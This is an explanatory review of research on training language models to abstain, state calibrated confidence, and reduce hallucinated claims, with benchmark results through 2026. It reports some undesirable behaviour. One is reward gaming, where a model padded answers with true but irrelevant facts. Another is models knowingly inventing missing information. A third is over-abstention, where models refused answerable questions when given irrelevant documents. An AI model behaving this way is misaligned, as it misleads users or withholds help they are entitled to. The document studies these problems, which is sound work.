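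Liu and Wang kept confidence and accuracy separate because training both with one reward failed. When they added a Brier term to the reward for right claims, about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. They suggest two reasons: right claims increasingly outnumbered wrong ones during training, and GRPO compares whole answers containing different claims, which obscures differences in calibration. The combined reward may also have been flawed because it could reward false claims. As printed in the paper, it gives each claim an extra 1 − (*z* − *c*)², where *z* is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the confidence. With the usual penalty of 0.6 per claim, the model could still earn 0.4 by making a false claim and giving it a confidence of zero.

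CURE's claims about people were right 65.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the original model and 47.1% for Chen's. Oddly, most of the gain came from the DPO step, which raised accuracy from 49.2% to 64.7% although both lists in each pair made the same claims. The results are also not quite comparable across models, because CURE lists its own claims, while separate software extracted the other models' claims.

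CURE's confidence scores are only fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.68 on the three main tests. On biographies, the original model's token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.69. Agreement between sampled answers did at least as well in Bouchard's tests on other models, but CURE needs to generate only one answer.

Software can then delete every claim whose confidence falls below a chosen cut-off and prompt the model to write up the rest, with the confidences shown. A cut-off of 0.5 would remove Holm's birthday, while a cut-off of 0.2 would keep it with a warning.

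### Making the claim less specific

If a model knows the year but is unsure of the day, deleting the whole date or marking it as uncertain hides that the model knows the year. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes selective abstraction, which replaces a doubtful claim with a less specific one. Its opening example is Google's chatbot Bard, which wrongly claimed in 2023 that the James Webb telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. It would have been correct to say only that the telescope had taken such pictures.

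The method involves no training. Prompts take an existing model through these steps:

1. Write an answer and split it into claims.
2. State a confidence for each claim.
3. For each claim below a cut-off, write a series of less and less specific versions and state a confidence for each. For Holm, these might be "born on 14 March 1902", "born in March 1902" and "born in 1902".
4. Keep the most specific version above the cut-off, or drop the claim if there is none.
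5. Join the claims back into a text.

To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues had to measure how much information a vaguer claim keeps. They ask how far the claim narrows down the possible subjects. If *n* of the *N* people in the database Wikidata fit a description, its information is

*I* = 1 − ln *n*/ln *N*.

A claim carries more information when it fits fewer people. Of the 12,352,844 people Wikidata listed, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, which gives "born in London" an information value of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting it keeps none. Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains, and risk is the share of the remaining claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

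The experiments used five models, including GPT-5.2, and averaged the risk over a range of coverages. Selective abstraction had a lower average risk than deleting claims, by 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact questions. It did only 7% to 8% better than a simpler prompt that asked the model to revise each doubtful claim without writing a series of versions. Allowing the model to be vague may therefore matter more than searching for the right level of vagueness.

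Some of the improvement comes automatically from making claims less specific, since "born in 1902" must be true if "born on 14 March 1902" is. The measure of information also treats equally rare facts as equally useful, even though a reader who needs the date would find it more useful than the others. In a separate comparison, people and language models generally preferred the abstracted answers to the originals. Goren and colleagues did not try supervised fine-tuning on the finished texts, which would remove the need for several prompts per answer.

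### Declining the whole answer

Wang and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and MiMo 7B, on short and long questions together. On short questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and a badly formatted response −0.2. By the rule given earlier, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 10%.

For long questions, they turned TriviaQA questions into open-ended ones and used the web documents that come with the data set as the reference. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, split each answer into claims and checked them against the documents, which the model being trained could not see. The reward was

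(1 if every claim is supported, otherwise 0) − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × density penalty.

The density penalty is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra detail and 1 for a bare one. The penalty is too weak to offset the greater risk of error in long answers. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, a one-claim answer earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, while a rich answer with 20 claims earns about 0.12.

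If the training reward counted a refusal with no claims as correct, as the evaluation did, a well-formatted refusal would receive an even higher reward, at least 0.8. Writing a detailed biography would then be the better choice only if the chance that *all* of it was right exceeded 80%. With 20 independent claims, each would need about a 99% chance of being right.

The table shows results on 100 prompts from each of two tests. In one version of the training, the judge also checked a summary of the model's reasoning.

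| Qwen3 4B | All claims right | Share of claims right | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, before training | 5.0% | 28.7% | 16.6 |
| FActScore, judge checks answer only | 44.0% | 52.2% | 5.2 |
| FActScore, judge also checks summary | 44.2% | 75.7% | 8.0 |
| LongFact, before training | 38.0% | 89.9% | 22.6 |
| LongFact, judge also checks summary | 73.0% | 97.3% | 14.7 |

Much of the rise from 5% to 44% on FActScore comes from refusals. The researchers read the answers and found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography requests, which could account for about 30 of the 44 points.

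The shorter answers still contained more correct claims. If the averages include refusals, multiplying the last two columns shows that the average FActScore response went from 4.8 right and 11.8 wrong claims to 6.1 right and 1.9 wrong. The version in which the judge checked only the answer ended with about 2.7 right and 2.5 wrong, a much worse result that the first column doesn't show.

MiMo improved less. Its share of correct claims on FActScore rose from 19.1% to 27.2%, while its claims per answer fell from 19.7 to 11.3. Its answers therefore contained slightly fewer correct claims, and most of the remaining claims were still wrong.

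### Whether the need for labels has gone

None of these methods needs a labelled answer for each claim, so several papers describe their training as free of human labels. The methods still need some way to judge each claim.

| Method | What decides whether a claim is right | Need for labels |
|---|---|---|
| FactTune-FS | Wikipedia, read by a small Llama model | moved to a reference text |
| FactTune-MC | agreement among 20 answers | gone from training |
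| Chen and colleagues | Google Search results, read by Llama 3.3 70B | moved to the web |
| Li and colleagues | Wikipedia, then a reward model | moved to before training |
| LoGU | Wikipedia or web search, read by GPT-4o | moved to a reference text |
| Linguistic calibration | answers in question-answering data sets | still there |
| CURE | web search results, through VeriScore | moved to the web |
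| Selective abstraction | the model's own stated confidence | no training |
| Wang and colleagues | documents from TriviaQA, read by a judge model | moved to a reference text |

Taking the labels from a text instead of a set of questions helps some developers. The hospital in the earlier example may have no set of questions about its procedures, but it probably has the procedures in writing. The method doesn't help in fields without reliable texts, which is partly why Tian and colleagues developed their second score.

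The choice of judge model also matters. In Wang and colleagues' early runs, results were worse when a Gemini Flash model replaced GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, although both had the same documents. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B as the stricter judge.

The methods that rely on the model alone still miss its consistent errors. If the model always gives the same wrong birthday for Holm, FactTune-MC gives the claim the highest score, and selective abstraction will probably leave it unchanged. Selective abstraction also needs verdicts on whether claims are correct to choose its cut-off. Goren and colleagues' procedure for finding a cut-off that meets a target risk uses such verdicts for a sample of answers, which covered 30% of the prompts in their tests.

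### What accuracy costs in detail

The table lists right and wrong claims per answer to show how many right claims each method lost in removing wrong ones. The last column gives the minimum ratio of the harm done by a wrong claim to the good done by a right one at which the change is worthwhile. The studies split text into claims differently, so only comparisons within a row are exact.

| Method and test | Change in right claims | Change in wrong claims | Worthwhile if the harm exceeds |
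|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune-FS, Llama 2, biographies | +4.9 | −3.2 | always |
| FactTune-MC, Llama 2, biographies | −0.9 | −3.1 | 0.28 |
| Chen and colleagues, six tests | +5.5 | −11.3 | always |
| LoGU, Mistral, biographies | −5.4 | −21.4 | 0.25 |
| LoGU, Mistral, WildHallu | −1.9 | −4.8 | 0.39 |
| LoGU, Mistral, LongFact | −6.6 | −2.5 | 2.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3, FActScore | +1.3 | −9.9 | always |
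| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3, LongFact | −6.0 | −1.9 | 3.2 |

The two rows where many correct claims were lost for each wrong one removed are both on LongFact, where the models were already right about 86% and 90% of the time. When only one claim in ten is wrong, a model that can only roughly identify its own errors will remove several correct claims for each wrong one. Improvement is much easier to show on biographies of less famous people, because so many of the claims are wrong to begin with. A method's results on biographies may therefore be a poor guide to how many correct claims it would remove on subjects the model knows well.

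#### Attempts to keep answers long

The obvious way to keep answers long is to reward detail. Chen and colleagues tried this with the second term of their reward and reported their results as averages over the six tests.

| Weight on detail (λ) | Weight on the judge (μ) | Right claims | Wrong claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
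| 0.01 | 0 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The last row has the most correct claims, but the judge preferred the original model's answers because the model in that row had learned to pad its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Neither a count of correct claims nor an accuracy score can detect this padding. The judge's preference limited it only while the weight on detail was small.

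Wang and colleagues tried two replacements for their density penalty. The first rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, but this barely changed the number of claims. They suspect the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. This made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the options on all three tests.

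Li and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added a reward for the number of claims to one based on FActScore. On the Wikipedia-based questions, recall rose from 0.47 to 0.62, and precision fell from 0.65 to 0.57. From the same starting model, their checklist reward did better than the combined reward on both measures, with recall of 0.66 and precision of 0.60. Padding can't satisfy a checklist, because only particular facts about the subject count. But a checklist can't reward a true and relevant fact that the base model never mentioned in its eight samples, though the truth estimate doesn't rule one out.

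Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so DPO may teach a model to prefer short answers instead of accurate ones. To control for length, Chen and colleagues used only preference pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 10%. Their DPO model's answers stayed detailed, with 25.7 correct claims compared with the original model's 23.5, but as noted above, GPT-4o usually preferred the original's answers.

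#### Letting the user choose

All these rewards fix the balance between accuracy and detail during training, but a student writing an overview and a journalist checking a date want different balances. CURE leaves part of the choice until after training. The penalty per claim during training determines which combinations of accuracy and recall the model can reach, and the confidence cut-off then selects one of them. Liu and Wang found that a penalty of 0.6 gave the best range. A penalty of 1 made the model too cautious, as one would expect, since even a claim certain to be right then brings no net reward.

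*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to follow a level of factuality stated in the prompt. Each fine-tuning example pairs a question and a requested level with a suitable answer. A user can then ask for only the information the model is, say, 90% confident in. Holm's biography would omit the date at that level but include it at a low enough one. In Mohamadi's experiment, training one short-answer model to follow a stated penalty worked worse than training separate models, so developers should check that the answers change with the level requested.

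## Testing whether trained abstention carries over and beats a simple filter

Developers usually test a model on prompts and questions much like the ones they trained it on. In use, the prompt may change, a search system may add documents, and another team may fine-tune the model on new facts. Any of these changes can undo the abstention training, so each needs its own test. The trained model should also beat a simple filter that withholds the answers the original model is least confident in.

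### Without the instruction to abstain

In half of their training prompts, Wang and colleagues told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and they left this instruction out of the other half. When they tested the model without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

In the main results, Qwen3 4B's abstention rate rose from 54% to 97% on one set of unanswerable questions, and from 6% to 74% on maths problems with no solution. If those gains depend on the instruction, users who don't supply it won't get them.

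It isn't clear why the model learned nothing from the training prompts without the instruction. Reinforcement learning can only reward abstentions that the model produces, and the model may have almost never abstained on those prompts. Other training has depended less on the prompt. ConfQA, for example, still removed a third of the wrong answers on DBpedia without its cautious prompt.

A harder test is to change how confident the prompt requires the model to be before answering. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B with prompts that stated this threshold. In one version the penalty for a wrong answer rose with the threshold, and in another it was fixed. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 at test time lowered the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered by about two percentage points in both versions. The models therefore responded slightly to the stated threshold, and tying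 the penalty to it during training did not make them respond more.

Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation. That works for a company that runs its own chatbot, but not for one that releases a model for others to prompt as they like. Either way, developers should run the same test questions with the usual instruction, with a reworded one and with none.

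### With retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested how this affects Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions in Chinese. They gave the model no documents, ten irrelevant ones, or one relevant and nine irrelevant ones. The irrelevant documents resembled the question in wording and meaning, as wrong search results often do.

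They compared the original model with two trained versions. One was trained with R-Tuning, with "I don't know" as the target for unknown questions. The other had similar targets, but every training prompt also contained irrelevant documents. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, calculated from the paper's precision and abstention rates.

| Documents in the prompt | Untrained | R-Tuning | Trained with irrelevant documents |
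|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 / 57.3 | 32.0 / 49.0 | 40.3 / 49.3 |
| Ten irrelevant | 10.7 / 53.0 | 8.3 / 20.0 | 33.3 / 24.3 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 86.3 / 13.7 | 79.3 / 13.7 | 64.3 / 12.7 |

Irrelevant documents caused a lot of over-abstention even before training. Without documents, the untrained model declined none of the questions it knew the answers to, but with ten irrelevant documents it declined 35.5% of them. R-Tuning raised these rates to 10.5% and 67.8%. Training with irrelevant documents lowered the rate with ten irrelevant documents to 27.0%, and in that condition the model gave three times as many right answers as the untrained model.

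The same training made the models worse when one document contained the answer. R-Tuning reduced right answers by seven points without reducing wrong ones, and the version trained with irrelevant documents reduced right answers by 22 points and wrong ones by one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the trained models declined questions they couldn't answer from memory and ignored the document that would have helped. When the researchers added relevant documents to the training, the model abstained on at most 6% of questions in any condition.

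These results come from one small model from 2024, and real searches often return something between the two extremes. They still show that a closed-book test is weak evidence of how a model will abstain once it has documents. Developers should also test the model with good, bad and mixed search results.

### After further fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on new facts, such as their own records. In *SEAT*, a later version of *Don't Make It Up*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects abstention. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which both declined questions about unfamiliar facts. They then taught each model one of three sets of new facts, two invented and one drawn from news published in the first half of 2025.

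Every method taught the models nearly all the new facts. The table shows how often human reviewers judged that the models, after this training, admitted they couldn't answer a separate set of unanswerable questions. Each range covers the three sets of facts.

| Fine-tuning method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA (a small set of added parameters) | 0–13% | 5–15% |
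| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| Replay (other data mixed in) | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

One test question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but Llama's training data ended before then. The original model replied that it had no information about this. After ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

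Shen and colleagues looked for a cause in Llama's internal representations. Before fine-tuning, the representations of questions Llama could answer were clearly separate from those of questions about invented subjects. After they fine-tuned all the parameters, the two groups overlapped, as if every question had become answerable.

Their method, SEAT, limits this drift in two ways. It freezes a randomly chosen share of the parameters. It also copies each training example, replaces its subject with an invented name, and penalises the model for treating the copy differently from how the original model would. The loss is

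loss = (loss on the new facts) + γ × (KL divergence from the original model on the altered examples),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model learns where one person was born, the second term discourages it from giving the same birthplace for a stranger. The method needs only the new facts and no examples of abstention.

The original developers had trained the models in this experiment to abstain, so the experiment doesn't directly test any of the training methods described earlier. The abstention those methods teach could be just as easy to undo, since ordinary fine-tuning on a few thousand DBpedia facts also removed most of the caution of a 70-billion-parameter model. Whoever fine-tunes a model later therefore needs to run the abstention test after every round.

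### When the question has no answer

A vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without stating the dog's weight. The model may know everything relevant about prednisone and should still not name a dose. *AbstentionBench* tests whether models notice such problems. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and covers six reasons to abstain:

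- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the question leaves out a necessary fact;
- the user's intention is unclear.

Some of the questions are maths and science problems paired with unanswerable copies, which the researchers made by deleting everything before the final question. If a model abstains on both versions, the missing information isn't why it abstains on the copy.

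One study tested 20 models, most of them from 2024, and measured how often each abstained when it should. Results ranged from near-perfect on a set of questions nobody can answer to almost zero on medical questions with missing details. Size hardly mattered: Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. The models seldom abstained when they shouldn't. A small Llama model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

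Surprisingly, abstention was 24% lower on average in two models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, than in the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even on maths and science, the subjects of their extra training. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, writing that something was missing, but then invented it and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* also describes models that detect the problem but fail to act on their doubt.

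A second comparison suggests that rewarding correct answers can reduce abstention. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers published a version after each training stage. Supervised and preference training mostly improved abstention, though not on questions with missing facts. Abstention then fell in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. This fits Shi and Gao's experiments, described earlier, in which the same kind of reward removed most or all of a model's abstentions.

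Work from later in 2025 suggests that the damage is reversible. Wang and colleagues trained two reasoning models on maths problems, a quarter of which had no answer. After training, Qwen3 4B abstained more on unanswerable questions. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. Its score on a maths competition for school students stayed the same on one year's paper and fell by 2.5 points on the other. The gains may still depend on the instruction to abstain. *AbstentionBench* also found that a system prompt listing the reasons to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

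Training a model only on questions it lacks the knowledge to answer gives it no examples of questions with false premises or missing facts. A developer whose users will ask such questions should test the model on them separately and include answerable versions.

### A filter, a selector and reinforcement learning

A simple filter needs no change to the model that writes the answers. Terven and colleagues built one for Qwen3 14B, an open model from 2025, and in October 2026 published a comparison with two kinds of training. The filter works like this:

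1. The model gives its best short answer.
2. A second prompt asks the same model whether that answer is correct. The software reads *z*, the difference between the model's raw scores for "True" and "False".
3. The software converts *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(α*z* + β)), using values of α and β fitted on 500 labelled questions.
4. If the probability is above the chosen threshold, the user sees the answer. Otherwise the system abstains.

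The first kind of training replaces the judge in step 2 with a trained selector. The researchers collected four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model to predict which of the 8,000 answers matched the labels. The second kind trains the answering model itself by reinforcement learning, using 504 questions and penalties for wrong answers. The researchers tried four versions, which differed in how many responses the algorithm compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold.

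The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and over three runs for each trained method. Scores are points per hundred questions, where a right answer adds 1 minus the threshold and a wrong one subtracts the threshold. None of the methods used NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, for training or for fitting α and β.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open: score | Coverage | Selective risk |
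|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in the prompt | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, groups of four | −0.94 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.81 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Groups of eight | −0.12 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.56 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Groups of eight, three thresholds | 0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| The same, with a fixed penalty | −2.67 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.69 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
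| Filter without step 3 | −7.52 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −22.94 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Filter | 2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the filter and made fewer errors on them. Its advantage was 1.83 points (99% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.59). At a threshold of 0.65, both answered about 40% of the questions, but selective risk was 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the filter. Nearly all of the gain in coverage came at 0.85, where the filter's estimate almost never reached the threshold. The filter released two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions with a selective risk of 11.3%.

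The simple filter's score stayed at 2.41 when the researchers also fitted it to the selector's 8,000 labelled answers, so having more labels doesn't explain the selector's success. The selector had learned something about questions and answers that the model's own "True" or "False" doesn't capture.

The reinforcement-learning comparisons were inconclusive. Larger groups, varied thresholds and a matching penalty each raised the average TriviaQA score, but all three confidence intervals included zero, and each effect changed direction between runs. The researchers didn't plan a direct test of reinforcement learning against the filter, but all four reinforcement-learning versions averaged lower scores than the filter on TriviaQA, and only one scored higher on NQ-Open. The twelve training runs took 23.7 hours on one machine, compared with 1.9 hours for the three selector runs.

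One weakness is that responses are compared only within a group. If every response in the group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The penalty has a direct effect only in groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

#### The second data set and the audit

On NQ-Open the selector did better than the filter on average but worse than a model that never answers. At the 0.65 threshold, every answer it released had an estimated chance above 65% of being right, but only 54% were right. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with the filter's 0.648. The probabilities fitted on TriviaQA were too high for the new questions. A developer could probably correct much of this overestimation with a few hundred labelled questions from the new subject.

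The grading makes the NQ-Open result less certain than it looks. In the review of 150 responses mentioned earlier, exact matching had rejected 40 correct answers, 21 from TriviaQA and 19 from NQ-Open. All 64 answers it had accepted were correct.

Correcting only the reviewed responses hardly changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA, which went from 1.83 to 1.80 points. On NQ-Open, it raised the selector's score from −1.20 to −0.40, with a 95% interval of −1.52 to 0.64. Most responses were not reviewed, so regrading all of them could raise the score above zero. The same grading errors affected training, because the selector learned to reject right answers in unexpected wording. Only one person did the review, and that person could see the listed answers.

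#### How this fits with reports of transfer

The NQ-Open result seems to conflict with TruthRL and with An and Xu's confidence reward, whose benefits carried over to question sets outside the training data. Part of the conflict arises because both studies mainly compared their models with prompting and other kinds of training. A method can beat those and still lose to always abstaining, as TruthRL did on MuSiQue. Terven's selector also improved on its own baseline on NQ-Open.

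Terven's results also don't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning. The run was a weak test because it used only 504 questions and an unreliable grader, and Wei and colleagues had found that a rule-based grader could ruin TruthRL too. The larger studies leave open whether a calibrated filter on the untrained model would have done as well with less effort.

In one of Zhou's experiments, training did improve on what a filter achieved alone. The researchers gave the model ten irrelevant documents and applied a two-stage filter that first checked whether the model was confident without them. They counted a response as good if it was a right answer or an abstention on an unknown question. The share of good responses was 52.3% for the untrained model with the filter, 62.0% for the model trained with irrelevant documents, and 72.9% for that trained model with the filter. The irrelevant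 documents had made the untrained model's answers worse, and a filter can reject bad answers but can't correct them.

That suggests testing four systems on the same questions, namely the original and the trained model, each with and without a filter.

### The leading models in late 2026

Most of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. The best public evidence on the largest commercial models comes from *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write 6,000 difficult questions, each with one short answer, from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The models get no documents or tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

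A grader sorts the responses into right (*c*), partly right (*p*), wrong (*i*) and abstained (*a*). The main score is

100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

which is Wei's truthfulness score with its default weights, so always abstaining scores zero. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. Unlike selective risk, it counts abstentions in the denominator and leaves out right answers.

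In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the score and suggest halving the penalty. Halving it would lower the threshold for answering from 1/2 to 1/3 and raise the models' scores without making them more reliable.

Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy, and Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 48. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with 67. The table compares it with earlier models. Figures marked with ~ are calculated from the published ones and ignore partly right answers where necessary.

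| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 39% | ~49% | ~−10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | ~22% | ~−6 | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | ~31% | 4.8 | ~49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | ~53% | ~40% | 13 | ~85% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 2026 | 79% | ~12% | 67 | ~57% |

The best score rose by more than 60 points in about a year. New questions don't explain the rise, since they lowered scores by two points on average. Claude Fable 5.2 would still score about 43 points with a penalty of 3.

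Most of the improvement seems to come from the newer model knowing more. Claude Fable 5.2 gets more than twice as many questions right as Claude 4.1 Opus, but its hallucination rate is no lower. On the questions it doesn't get right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining. These questions are harder than the ones the older model missed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign that the newer model is better at recognising what it doesn't know.

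Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates in the ranking, at 4%. But Argon can have answered at most about half the questions correctly, because it was already in the October ranking, when the highest score was 48. On these figures, Argon would be a better choice than Claude Fable 5.2 only for a user who thinks a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right one does good.

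The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself. A model that always abstains has a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to some questions it now declines, amounting to ten of every thousand asked, its rate would rise from about 57% to 60% even though it made no new errors.

Incentives have shifted a little since Kalai and colleagues complained that benchmarks reward guessing. The company's Intelligence Index, which ranks models on nine tests, now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on these questions and 5% to avoiding hallucination.

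Public documents reveal little about how the leading laboratories train models to abstain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) leads with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. The rankings don't show how models were trained either, because more knowledge, longer reasoning or training to abstain could produce the same score. They also test models only without documents and with an instruction to admit ignorance, so a high score doesn't show that a model will abstain when it has documents or lacks that instruction.
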